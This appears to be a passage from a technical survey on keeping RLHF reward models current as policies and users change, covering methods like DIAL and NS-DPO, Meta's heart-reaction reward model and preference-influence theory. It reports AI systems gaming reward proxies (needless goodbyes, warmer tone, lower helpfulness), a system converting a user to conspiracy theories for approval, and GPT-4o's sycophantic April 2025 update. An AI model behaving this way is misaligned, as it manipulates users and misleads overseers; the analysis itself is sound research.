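| Task and model | DPO | Standard RLHF | Corrected, three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 43.7% | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 76.1% | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 64.8% | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 70.3% | 64.9% | 79.8% |
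| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.4% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 67.6% | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The gains are large, but the weights may not be the main reason for them. In a separate run, standard RLHF won 59.6% of the time. Changing only the KL reference raised this to 67.5%, and the full two-stage method reached 68.6%. The extra 1.1 points come from a single run and are smaller than the two or three points by which results with the same model varied between runs.

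The weights were also very weak in practice. Raw weights for whole answers can be enormous, so the researchers raised them to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of 80 into 1.004. The experiments are good evidence for moving forward in stages, but much weaker evidence for reweighting old votes.

The method requires the probability that the old policy would write each answer in the archive. A company can calculate this if it has kept the old model, but an archive of user votes often mixes answers from many versions of the model.

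### Making old and new answers look alike

Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, offer a method called DIAL that doesn't need those probabilities. It uses old answers with votes and new answers without votes. A language model turns each prompt and answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which feeds two small output layers:

- The critic tries to give old answers high scores and new answers low ones. The difference between its average scores estimates the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one set of embeddings would have to move to match the other.
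- The reward head learns from the old votes with the usual Bradley–Terry penalty.

Training adjusts the language model so that the critic fails and the reward head succeeds. If it works, the embeddings keep what users care about and lose what distinguishes old answers from new ones. Wu and Choudhury prove that the error on new answers is at most the error on old answers plus K/2 times the Wasserstein distance, where K limits how quickly the reward can change.

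The tests covered four kinds of transfer. Accuracy rose from 62.1% to 66.1% when a reward model trained on English judged Korean, Thai and Chinese, and from 67.1% to 70.3% when it moved from tidy text to messy internet posts. With ten labelled examples, it rose from 84.5% to 92.0%. In the hardest test, from short argument fragments to full student essays, the rank correlation with human marks rose from 0.51 to 0.56. A model trained on marked essays reached 0.86, which means much of the loss remained.

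None of these tests involved a policy that had changed through training. If training makes the new answers far more flattering than the old ones, flattery becomes one of the easiest ways to tell them apart. Embeddings that hide the difference between old and new answers could then hide the flattery from the reward head too. The proof also assumes that the same true reward applies to old and new answers, so DIAL can't correct for changes in what users want.

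*Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) updates the reward model without new votes, on the stronger assumption that the newly trained policy's answer is better than the previous policy's. If users dislike the change, the reward model learns the opposite of their preference.

### Hearts on Meta's chatbot

The experiments so far replaced users with answer keys, gold models or existing data sets. Han and colleagues instead trained a chatbot on real users' reactions and then measured how people responded to it. Meta AI users can react to a message with a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction, and they do so on about 0.1% of messages. The researchers chose hearts partly because they correlated with users returning. Giving hearts at a rate 10 points higher on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of being active in the second week,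 compared with 5% for thumbs-ups.

The reward model P[Love] was trained on a million examples to predict whether a message would get a heart. Hearts are rare, so messages with hearts were oversampled to make up 10% of the examples. On 5,000 conversations from after the training period, the model's AUROC was 0.85, meaning it had an 85% chance of scoring a randomly chosen message with a heart above a randomly chosen one without.

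Next they looked back at ten earlier versions of the chatbot. For each one, they averaged the P[Love] scores of its answers to the same 10,000 prompts and compared the average with the change in hearts when real users tried that version. The correlation was 0.95.

Finally, they used P[Love] to train new versions, alongside separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. They gave it a weight of 0.1 in a "moderate" version and 0.3 in an "aggressive" one, and tested both against a baseline, with at least a million prompts for each:

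| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average P[Love] score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Rise in P[Love] score | | 18% | 33% |
| Rise in live hearts | | 9.7% | 28% |
| 95% interval for the live rise | | 0.7% to 18.7% | 18.7% to 37.4% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |

The aggressive version became more cheerful and sometimes said goodbye for no reason. When someone typed gibberish, it said goodbye, then said it again after every further message. The goodbyes came from the training data, where people often left a heart at the end of a conversation, so messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. Both new versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

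But goodbyes explain little of the rise in hearts. They became about 2 percentage points more common, and if each was still twice as likely to earn a heart, they would raise total hearts by only about 2%. Most of the 28% rise must come from something else, probably the warmer tone. The spread of "bye" is more useful as a visible sign that the policy was copying features of well-liked messages.

P[Love] was not clearly stale in this experiment. Users left more hearts, and both predicted increases were within the margin of error of the live increases. But the average helpfulness score fell by 0.25, which under the Bradley–Terry model means that people would prefer the baseline's answer about 56% of the time. The researchers also found that P[Love] was poor at telling factual answers from false ones. Even an accurate prediction of hearts was an incomplete measure of a good answer, and retraining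 P[Love] on newer hearts wouldn't fix that.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), about another chatbot in public use, reports similar problems with thumbs-up clicks. Users tended to click at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries are common. They seldom rewarded a clarifying question, even when it led to a good answer, so the reward model came to prefer long answers over clarifying questions. It could also raise its accuracy by recognising the type of task, because some tasks attract more thumbs-ups than others. After a failed experiment, the developers stopped using the reward model's scores as a direct training target and used them only as one of several signals for choosing among finished answers.

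### What the correlation of 0.95 measures

The correlation of 0.95 shows that P[Love] could predict which of Meta's ordinary updates would attract more hearts. It is weaker evidence that the model would stay accurate. With only ten updates, the 95% interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, assuming the updates are independent. The test also used past versions, so some of the training votes may have come from the same period as the updates.

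A correlation also doesn't reveal any error that all the updates share. If users had become half as likely to leave a heart, every predicted rate would have been double the actual rate, and the correlation would still have been 0.95. AUROC has the same limitation because it depends only on the order of the scores.

Most importantly, the developers hadn't trained any of the ten versions to earn hearts. The versions' answers differed for other reasons, so nothing had pushed them towards the messages that P[Love] overrated. In the worked example with three answers, the reward also had a correlation of 0.78 with approval before training, but strong training still reduced approval to 30%. The only results for versions trained on P[Love] itself are the moderate and aggressive ones. These are encouraging for a single round of training at those weights, but they provide little evidence about a second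 round that starts from a chatbot that already says goodbye often.

Han and colleagues suggest checking P[Love] before each release and separately checking helpfulness, accuracy and safety. The separate checks become essential once P[Love] is also a training target, because a new version can then pass the P[Love] check by exploiting errors in P[Love]. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) also recommends testing the trained policy with something other than the reward model used to train it.

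### Accuracy on later data

No published work from 2026 appears to measure how a reward model's accuracy on user votes declines as the votes get newer. The AUROC of 0.85 on Meta's chatbot is from 2025 and covers only one later sample, with no earlier sample for comparison.

*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) is the closest result from that year, though it studied chatbots rather than reward models. It compared models trained and tested on prompts from different sources with models trained and tested on prompts from the same source. When the sources were different time periods, the mismatched model lost 44% of comparisons and won 37%. When they were different user groups or regions, it lost 88% and won at most 2%. In these data, a change of user group or region did far more harm than a change of time period.

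A company with dated votes could measure the decline. It would train one reward model on votes up to January and test it on each later month's votes, alongside a second model trained on votes from just before that month. The difference in accuracy shows the effect of staleness, because both models are tested on the same votes. The second model is needed because the first model's accuracy could also fall if the newer answers are harder to judge.

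### Telling the causes apart

Suppose the reward model predicts that a new policy will raise approval from 70% to 80%, but live approval stays at 70%. If the team has kept the old policy running for a random share of users, it can compare the two policies' current approval. If the old policy's approval has fallen to 60%, the new policy is 10 points better, as predicted. If the old policy still gets 70%, the new policy is no better.

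More generally, let e(A, t) be the approval that the reward model predicts for a set of answers A minus the approval they actually get in period t. The current error on new answers then splits into three parts:

$$e(\text{new},\text{now})=\underbrace{e(\text{old},\text{then})}_{\text{original error}}+\underbrace{e(\text{old},\text{now})-e(\text{old},\text{then})}_{\text{users have moved}}+\underbrace{e(\text{new},\text{now})-e(\text{old},\text{now})}_{\text{policy has moved}}$$

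Say the reward model predicts 70% approval for a set of old answers, which was correct last year, but only 62% of today's users approve of them. It predicts 80% for new answers to the same prompts, but only 65% of users approve. Of this 15-point error, 8 points come from the change in users and 7 from the change in the policy. With 1,000 votes in each group, the typical random error in each part is about 2 points, so a small team could run this test.

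The split can be misleading if users' tastes have changed in a way that mainly affects the new answers. For example, if users have tired of flattery and the old answers contain none, the whole loss will appear under "policy has moved". The old set should therefore include a few answers with each quality that has become more common in the new ones.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Reward rises in training while live approval is flat | The reward model overrates the new answers, or users' bar has risen | Run the old policy at the same time and see whether its approval has fallen |
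| Errors concentrated in recent data, on old and new answers alike | Users have moved, or different people are voting | Have today's users judge reference items again, then compare the same voters or groups over time |
| Errors concentrated in new answer styles, even within one week | The policy has moved | Show old and new styles side by side and check whether the reward model predicts the winner |
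| Every score too high, but the order is right | A general rise in standards | Check that accuracy on new comparison labels hasn't fallen |
| Errors concentrated in new topics | The prompts have changed | Give the old policy the new prompts and see whether the errors remain |
| One phrase or habit spreads as scores rise | The reward model overrates a surface feature | Remove the phrase from saved answers, then compare the change in score with users' verdicts |
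| Live reactions rise as predicted while other measures fall | The reaction is an incomplete target, and the reward model may be accurate | Have independent raters judge helpfulness and accuracy |
| Errors high from the first day | Inconsistent votes or a weak reward model | Ask the same people about the same answers twice on one day |

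## Retraining on time-stamped feedback

A team replacing a stale reward model has to choose which votes to train on, how much weight to give each vote, which model to start from, and how long to wait before the next refresh. Researchers have tested all four choices, but nearly always with a language model simulating the users, and usually one with fixed preferences. Their results therefore need some adjustment before a team applies them to several years of real votes.

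### Which votes to keep

Wolf and colleagues ran the whole RLHF cycle four times in a row. In each round, the latest policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts, and a gold reward model picked the better answer in each pair. The researchers trained a much smaller reward model on these picks and then trained the policy against it. They compared three ways of using the earlier rounds' comparisons:

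| Training data in round four | Comparisons | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| Latest round only | 1,000 | Lowest of the three |
| Equal sample from every round | 1,000 | Slightly higher |
| Everything | 4,000 | Highest |

All three did better than a single round of RLHF, whose gold score turned negative once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point passed about 200. The first two options use the same number of comparisons and scored about the same, so the advantage of keeping everything probably comes mostly from having four times as much data. But keeping everything makes each round take longer to train than the last.

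The gold model applied the same standard in every round, so no comparison went out of date. The experiment is therefore good evidence against discarding votes just because an older version of the chatbot wrote the answers, but it can't show what to do when the users have changed too. One compromise is to keep all the votes but halve their weight for each round of age. The latest of four rounds then carries 53% of the weight instead of 25%, and the 4,000 comparisons are equivalent to about 2,650 equally weighted ones. Wolf and colleagues did not test this compromise.

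A team could also keep its old reward models instead of its old votes. Wolf and colleagues tried averaging the scores of all the reward models, taking the lowest score, and averaging the models' parameters. With reward models of 70 million parameters, no method was clearly better than using the newest model alone. With 160 million parameters, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score improved results the most and came close to training on all the data. If users' preferences had changed, averaging would give each outdated model as much influence as the newest one.

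### A reward that depends on the date

Non-Stationary DPO (NS-DPO), which Son and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, keeps all the votes and gives older ones less weight. It starts from a time-dependent Bradley–Terry model, in which the reward r(x, y, t) of an answer can change with the time step t:

$$P_t(y_c \text{ beats } y_r)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_c,t)-r(x,y_r,t)\big)$$

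The method doesn't reconstruct the reward for every past date. It fits only the reward at the present time T and treats each old vote as weaker evidence about it. For comparisons i with dates t_i, the loss is

$$-\sum_i \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1}\log\sigma\big(r(x_i,y_{c,i},T)-r(x_i,y_{r,i},T)\big)$$

This is the usual Bradley–Terry penalty multiplied by a discount, as in the bandit algorithms. A developer can train a separate reward model with it. To train the policy directly, Son and colleagues use the same step as ordinary DPO. They rearrange the formula for the best policy to get the reward, which equals β log(π/π_ref) plus a constant that is the same for every answer to the prompt. The constant cancels, which leaves

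$$-\sum_i \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1}\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_{c,i}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{c,i}\mid x_i)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_{r,i}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{r,i}\mid x_i)}\right)$$

With γ = 1 this is ordinary DPO, and other values need no extra computation.

Son and colleagues divided their data into 100 time steps and mostly used a discount factor of 0.95. If preferences change at step 81, only 20% of the votes come from after the change, but they carry 65% of the weight. Suppose that 70% of users preferred a chatty answer to a brief one before the change and 30% do so afterwards. With β = 0.5 and both answers equally likely at the start, training gives these results:

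| Training data | Weight of votes after the change | Estimated share preferring chatty | Chatty answers from the trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All votes, equal weight | 20% | 62% | 73% |
| All votes, discount 0.95 | 65% | 44% | 39% |
| Only votes after the change | 100% | 30% | 16% |

Discounting puts the two answers in the right order but makes the preference look much weaker than it is. A test that counts only how often a model picks the right winner would miss this error. If the change came at step 88 or later, the old votes would still have more than half the weight, and the order would be wrong too.

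### How the error bound compares with the stationary one

To analyse the method, Son and colleagues make the same assumptions as for linear bandits, with d features and a variation budget of V over T steps. They split the error in the estimated weights into two parts. For n comparisons, ignoring constants and a small term that keeps the weights bounded, the error is at most

$$\underbrace{\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}}_{\text{learning}}\;+\;\underbrace{\frac{V}{T(1-\gamma)^{3/2}}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}}_{\text{tracking}}$$

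with probability at least 1 − δ. The two parts are the noise and lag that discounted bandit algorithms also have to balance. The extra noise from a smaller discount factor appears only when Son and colleagues convert this error into lost reward, as a factor of √(T(1 − γ)). They set

$$\gamma=1-\sqrt{\frac{V}{dT}}$$

and prove that the expected loss of reward is then at most of order d√V · n^(−1/4), ignoring logarithmic factors. Standard methods have a bound of order n^(−1/2) if preferences never change. Halving the standard bound takes four times as many comparisons, and halving the bound for NS-DPO takes sixteen times as many.

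Both are upper bounds, so the comparison doesn't prove that drift makes learning this much slower. An earlier analysis of DPO with fixed preferences and random labelling errors also gave a rate of n^(−1/4). The NS-DPO bound also assumes that V is known and that every time step supplies roughly the same number of comparisons, so more data means a longer period. If users' tastes drift at a steady pace, V grows in proportion to n, and the guarantee stops improving.

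### Experiments with simulated drift

The first test used artificial data with eight features and 20 comparisons per time step. The true weights stayed fixed for 33 steps, rotated to new values over the next 33, and then stayed there. NS-DPO picked the right answer more than 80% of the time with any discount factor from 0.5 to 0.97. The formula above gives 0.94 for this amount of movement, which is inside that range. A sliding window did as well only if its length suited the data. It worked best at 33 steps, the length of the final stable period, because longer windows included conflicting votes.

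The other tests fine-tuned Llama 2, an open model with seven billion parameters, on three kinds of simulated change:

| Change | Training comparisons | Accuracy of NS-DPO against ordinary DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Survey opinions drift from the US to Germany, Japan or Brazil | 10,000 | Above 60% against about 55% |
| Labels switch from one reward model to another | 10,000 | Up to 20 points higher |
| Labels switch from helpfulness to safety | 15,000 | Up to 20 points higher after a sudden change, over 10 after a gradual one |
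| No change | 10,000 | About the same |

The largest gains came when the change was recent and reversed nearly all the labels. In the country test, the researchers also tried writing the time step into each prompt and training with ordinary DPO, but this hardly helped. A team therefore shouldn't expect a model to learn what a date implies just because the date is in the prompt.

All of this drift was artificial and much of it was extreme. The country test used only answers on which the two countries differed by at least 20 points. In the switch between reward models, NS-DPO did no better than ordinary DPO unless more than 70% of the labels reversed. On Chatbot Arena in 2024, users' choices between frozen models showed no overall drift, so discounting may bring little benefit on real comparison labels.

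The test on unchanged preferences could also have missed a small loss of accuracy. With a discount factor of 0.95, 10,000 comparisons give about as much information as 3,850 equally weighted ones, which makes the random error 1.6 times as large. The test set had 500 comparisons, so the measured accuracy has a typical error of about 2 points.

In the helpfulness and safety experiment, Son and colleagues calculated the discount factor from the change point c, which they knew because they had created the change:

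$$\gamma=1-\frac{\log 100}{100-c}$$

This formula gives votes from before the change about 1% of the weight or less. For a change at step 81, γ is 0.76, and the 15,000 comparisons count as about 1,100 equally weighted ones. A team that knew the date of the change could do better by deleting everything before it, which would leave 3,000 comparisons. The experiment shows that a well-chosen discount works, but not that a team could find one without knowing when its users changed.

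### Choosing the discount on recent votes

A team can choose the discount factor by testing which one best predicts its newest votes:

1. Set aside the votes from the most recent period.
2. Train one reward model for each of several discount factors on the earlier votes. Include a factor of 1, which means no discounting.
3. Compare the models' average penalty on the votes set aside.
4. Retrain with the best factor on all the votes, including the newest.

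In the example with chatty and brief answers, suppose the team sets aside the last five of the 100 steps. The average penalty is 0.84 without discounting, 0.68 with a discount factor of 0.95 and 0.61 with a factor of 0.8. The team would pick 0.8, and a few hundred votes would be enough to tell the candidates apart. The penalty is a better guide than accuracy here because the two discounted models predict the same winner and differ only in how strong a preference they predict.

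The test votes must be the most recent ones, because a random sample from the whole archive would consist mostly of old votes and would favour no discounting. Repeating the test with earlier cut-off dates reduces the risk that one unusual month decides the result. This method can't account for changes after the last vote, and the best discount factor may differ between topics.

### Drift or noise

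Discounting treats a person's latest vote as the best evidence of what they want now, but people also change their answers by accident. In Keswani and colleagues' kidney-allocation study, some participants came to consider fewer features of the patients over time, while others' decisions seemed to vary at random. Averaging old and new votes reduces this random noise. Even the first pattern is ambiguous, because someone who considers fewer features may have settled on a principle or may just be tired of the survey.

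The study's design suggests a way to measure the difference. Six choices appeared twice in every session and again in later sessions. Write w for the share of repeated choices that get different answers within a session and a for the share that do so between sessions. If slips are independent and equally common in both periods, the share of opinions that really changed is

$$\frac{a-w}{1-2w}$$

If 10% of answers differ when the same question is repeated on the same day, and 18% differ when it is repeated half a year later, then 10% of opinions have changed. A team that looked only at the 18% would overestimate the drift and choose too short a memory.

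### Which model to start from

Wolf and colleagues tried three starting points for the policy in each new round: the model from before any RLHF, the latest policy, and a blend of the two. Starting from the pre-RLHF model was the most reliable. Policies that continued from the latest version over-optimised again in the second round, and their average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth. Runs with the blend improved from round to round, but those that had gone badly wrong did not recover.

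Ackermann and colleagues had better results by updating their policy in stages while correcting for its changing answers. Its win rate rose from 68.6% after two stages to 74.4% after four and 74.9% after five, in a single run. Wolf and colleagues penalized their policy very little for moving away from its starting point (β = 0.0001), so each round could do damage that the next one had to undo. Continuing from the latest policy is probably safer when each stage is a small step.

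The starting point matters more when tastes have changed, because a trained policy also preserves the old tastes. In an earlier example, a trained policy still gave the first of two answers 88% of the time after tastes had reversed and 73% of users preferred the second. Suppose a new reward model captures the reversal perfectly. If the developer uses the old policy as both the starting point and the reference for the KL penalty, with β = 0.5, training ends with the two answers equally likely. If the developer instead uses the original model, which gave each answer half the time, training ends with the first answer at 12%. The new votes are the same in both cases, but with the old policy they only cancel out the previous round of training.

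### How often to refresh

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, compared several schedules at Google DeepMind. The policy was a model with nine billion parameters, and a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro stood in for the users:

| Schedule | When the models change | How they change |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | Once, after all the feedback | Training from the initial models |
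| Periodic | After every 25,600 choices | Training from the initial models on all the feedback so far |
| Online | After every 64 choices | Small updates to the current models |

According to Asghari and colleagues, periodic training works better than offline training, and shorter periods work better still, but the computation soon becomes a burden. With 200,000 choices there are about eight periods. Because training in each period reuses all the earlier data, the reward model processes about 36 periods' worth of choices in total. Halving the length of each period would nearly double that.

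Small online updates avoid this problem, but earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented the collapse by adding a small positive number to every training signal. Their full algorithm, which also uses estimates of its uncertainty to choose which answers to compare, needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match offline training on 200,000. Part of that gain comes from choosing better comparisons, so the result doesn't show how much fresh feedback helps by itself. The experiment also didn't test drift, because the simulated users never changed.

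Retraining the reward model too often can make the final policy worse. When Ackermann and colleagues retrained theirs after every 10,000 training samples, the final policy was significantly worse than when they retrained after every 100,000. They suspect the cause was the value function, a part of the training algorithm that predicts future reward. It was inaccurate for roughly the first 20,000 samples after each change of reward model, so the policy spent much of its time learning from bad predictions. A shorter interval looked better early in training, which could matter to a team that can train only briefly.

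A reward model can be updated at fixed intervals or when there are warning signs. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) used both approaches, with a stronger model as the judge. Where the reward model learned from examples in its prompt, the researchers updated it when they saw signs of over-optimisation. Where they fine-tuned it on the judge's grades, they updated it at fixed intervals, such as every few hundred training steps, and found that the exact interval made little difference within a reasonable range.

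These intervals count training steps, so they deal with changes in the policy. Users change by the month, whether or not anyone is training. To set an interval for that kind of change, suppose the chatbot loses a further a thumbs-ups a month for every month since the last refresh, and a refresh costs as much as losing C thumbs-ups. With L months between refreshes, the average monthly cost is C/L + aL/2, which is smallest at

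$$L=\sqrt{\frac{2C}{a}}$$

If C is 100,000 and a is 5,000, the best interval is about six months. If users change four times as fast, it falls to about three months. Wolf and colleagues found that most methods gained little after the third round, but their users had fixed tastes, so the reward model eventually had little left to learn. When users keep changing, later rounds can still be worthwhile.

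### Adapting without retraining

A reward model that could adjust to new users from a few of their choices would make many of these refreshes unnecessary. Language models often learn a task from examples in the prompt without any change to their parameters, which is called in-context learning. Sun and colleagues prove that in-context learning can fail for comparison labels, even with unlimited examples and perfect training.

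Their proof covers a simplified transformer with a single layer of linear attention. Such a model summarises a new user's choices as one average. Each choice counts as +1 or −1, multiplied by the difference φ between the two answers' features. If θ holds the weights that the user gives to the features, this average approaches

$$\mu(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\tanh\!\left(\tfrac12\,\varphi\cdot\theta\right)\varphi\right]$$

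The model then multiplies the average by a fixed matrix to estimate θ. But the tanh curve flattens for strong preferences, and no fixed matrix can undo that for every possible user.

For example, suppose there is one feature, the feature difference is always +1 or −1, and all the users in training had preferences of strength 1, so they picked their favourite 73% of the time. Each user's average is 0.46 in size, and the model learns to multiply it by 2.16 to recover the strength of 1. A new user with a preference of strength 3 picks the favourite 95% of the time and has an average of 0.91. The model multiplies this by 2.16, estimates a strength of 1.96, and predicts that the user will pick the favourite 88% of the time. With several features, the model can underestimate some weights more than others and so pick the wrong answer.

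Sun and colleagues' theorem is narrower than their claim that adaptation from comparisons alone is fundamentally impossible. With enough varied comparisons, fitting an ordinary Bradley–Terry model to the new user's choices does recover the weights, but the kind of model the theorem covers can't do this in one fixed step. A deeper network might do better, though GPT-2, the small 2019 transformer they tested, had similar trouble. It was right 92.5% of the time for simulated users like those in its training data and 69.4% for a new type of user.

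Their remedy is to record how long each choice takes, since people usually decide faster when they have a strong preference. In a standard model of decision-making, the average choice divided by the average response time is proportional to φ · θ, without the flattening. With response times, GPT-2's accuracy on the new type of user rose to 87.5%. In a smaller test with 42 real people choosing between foods, accuracy rose from 63.1% to 70.5% with 16 examples. This signal would be harder for a chatbot team to use, because the time before a click also depends on how long the answers are and whether the user is distracted.

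### Feedback before and after an answer

An assistant can ask what a user wants before it acts, or learn from the user's reaction afterwards. Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026) prove in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* that an assistant that asks only when it is unsure can't follow a change in preferences unless it also learns from the user's reactions.

In their proof, the user prefers one action up to some moment and another from then on, and the switch is equally likely to come at any of T rounds. The user's requests look the same before and after. The assistant is always confident, so it never asks, and it ignores all corrections. Its actions therefore can't depend on when the switch happened. In round t, the old action is wrong if the switch has already come, which has probability t/T, and the new action is wrong otherwise. Whatever the assistant does, its expected number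 of mistakes is at least

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\min(t,\,T-t)\approx\frac T4$$

or about 250 in 1,000 rounds. An assistant that updates its memory after the first correction makes at most one mistake per switch.

Liang and colleagues tested this with simulated users in two settings, a household robot and online shopping. The assistants first learned each user's preferences. The researchers then changed the preferences, let the assistants learn again, and tested them without any feedback:

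| Feedback the assistant could use | Robot, before the change | Robot, after | Shopping, before | Shopping, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, and no memory | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Questions before acting | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Corrections after acting | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| Both | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

In the robot test, the assistant that only asked questions did worse after the change than one with no memory, because it was confident in its outdated notes and stopped asking. In the shopping test, it did much better than the assistant without memory, so the failure is less general in practice than in the proof. The proof also wouldn't apply to an assistant that sometimes asked even when it was confident, for the same reason that forced exploration helps a bandit algorithm.

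A reward model trained before release and never updated is like the assistant that ignores corrections. Votes on the chatbot's live answers supply the missing feedback, but they carry less information than the corrections in the proof, which reveal the right action. A thumbs-down shows only that one answer was wrong, so a reward model will usually need many votes to recover from each change.

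## When the model changes what its users approve of

The methods described so far assume that drift comes from outside the chatbot. If the chatbot itself changes what its users like, new votes partly measure the chatbot's influence, and a team that discards old votes loses its record of what users wanted before that change.

### How forgetting tightens the loop

As an illustration, suppose 55% of users would prefer chatty answers to brief ones if the chatbot had no influence on them. Under the Bradley–Terry model this is a reward gap of 0.2. Suppose also that people grow fond of whatever they see often, so that the gap in each month is

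$$g_{t+1}=0.2+2\left(q_t-\tfrac12\right)$$

where q_t is the share of chatty answers in the month before. Every month, the developer refits the reward model and trains the policy with β = 0.5, starting from a model that gives both styles equally often. After six months, the choice of votes makes a large difference:

| Votes behind the reward model | Users who prefer chatty answers | Chatty answers from the policy |
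|---|---|---|
| First month only | 60% | 60% |
| All months, equal weight | 65% | 73% |
| Latest month only | 71% | 86% |

Using only the latest month of feedback causes the most drift here, although it would be the best way to keep up with drift that came from outside. By then, 71% of users do prefer chatty answers, so the reward model isn't stale. Dynamic regret doesn't depend on why users like an answer, so measuring it wouldn't reveal the problem.

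The strength of the influence is an assumption. If it were half as strong, the preference for chatty answers would level off at 59% instead of 72%. If people instead grew tired of what they saw often, the loop would counteract the change.

### Preferences that the system can change

Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a Markov decision process. At each step the system observes a state s, takes an action a, and receives a reward from a fixed function. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, add the person's cognitive state θ, which covers anything that affects the person's verdicts, including preferences, beliefs and moods. Their dynamic reward Markov decision process has two main parts:

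$$\mathcal T(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t),\qquad R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

The transition function gives the probability of each next state and next θ, so an action can change the person's preferences as well as the situation. Each θ has its own reward function. The same action can therefore be good under one θ and bad under another, and someone has to decide which θ to use when evaluating it.

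Their main example concerns Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories or leave him alone. If it shows him the theories, he is a believer at the next step. If it leaves him alone, he has his original views. His rewards depend on which Bob is judging:

| | Leave Bob alone | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob with his original views | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a believer | −100 | 100 |

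Suppose the system maximises total approval, with Bob judging each step by his views at the time. Leaving him alone for H steps scores 10H. Showing him theories throughout scores −100 at the first step and 100 at each later one, for a total of 100(H − 2). Over two steps, leaving him alone scores higher, by 20 to 0. Converting him scores higher over three steps, by 100 to 30, and over ten steps, by 800 to 100. Training for later approval is enough to favour the conversion, even if the system has no goal of persuading anyone.

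Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for two sets of preferences, where the first can change into the second but not back. If the highest achievable long-run average reward is greater after the change than without it, then every optimal policy makes the change when the horizon is long enough.

A short horizon doesn't solve the problem, because some kinds of influence are rewarded immediately. Clickbait gets a click today but loses the user's trust later, so a system that optimizes only for the next step will choose it. A system with a longer horizon may avoid it, which was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons for its recommendations.

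### Which preferences should count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers and find a serious objection to each. The middle column assumes that Bob starts with his original views and that the system has many steps:

| Whose verdict counts | What happens to Bob | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The system converts him | It pays to make people easier to please |
| The person at the end | The system converts him, even with a single step | Earlier objections count for nothing |
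| The person at the start | The system leaves him alone | People can't change their minds, and a Bob who starts as a believer stays one |
| The person as they would have been without the AI | The system leaves him alone | The AI can't help people to improve on their natural course, and harmful influence is still possible |
| The person at each moment, if the AI leaves the course of their preferences unchanged | The system leaves him alone | Very few useful actions may qualify |
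| The person now, looking one step ahead | The system leaves him alone | Influence with an immediate reward still pays, and the system can't plan |
| One set of preferences chosen as the right one | It depends on the choice | Someone has to make that choice for the user |
| Every set of preferences the person could have, all of which must find the AI at least as good as no AI | The system leaves him alone | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

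Serving someone's initial preferences can change them for the worse. In another example, which Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that serves his initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there.

Existing training methods already imply one of these answers, usually without anyone choosing it. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time count the person's preferences at each moment. Standard RLHF is closest to counting their preferences at the end, because people rate an answer after it has affected them. A developer who fits a reward model once and then trains the chatbot on long conversations counts their preferences at the start. Refitting the reward model from time to time may not undo a change, since Bob, once converted, will vote for more conspiracy theories.

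The analysis assumes that the system has complete information about every possible set of preferences and how each action changes them, which real systems lack. Most of the rules also add up rewards from different moments as if they were on one scale, which philosophers dispute. The examples prove that each rule can fail, but they don't show how often it would in a real chatbot.

### The GPT‑4o update of April 2025

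On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT‑4o in ChatGPT that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

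OpenAI's standard evaluations before release generally looked good. The company also gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test and compared their clicks, choices between answers and usage with those of other users. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but no pre-release evaluation measured sycophancy. OpenAI went with the users' reactions and released the update.

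By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later called the release the wrong decision. Its evaluations hadn't been broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy, and its A/B tests had lacked the right signals. The company promised to add sycophancy tests and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good.

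This episode shows that recent feedback isn't necessarily better. The A/B test recorded current users' reactions to the model OpenAI was about to release, so their votes were misleading even though they were up to date.

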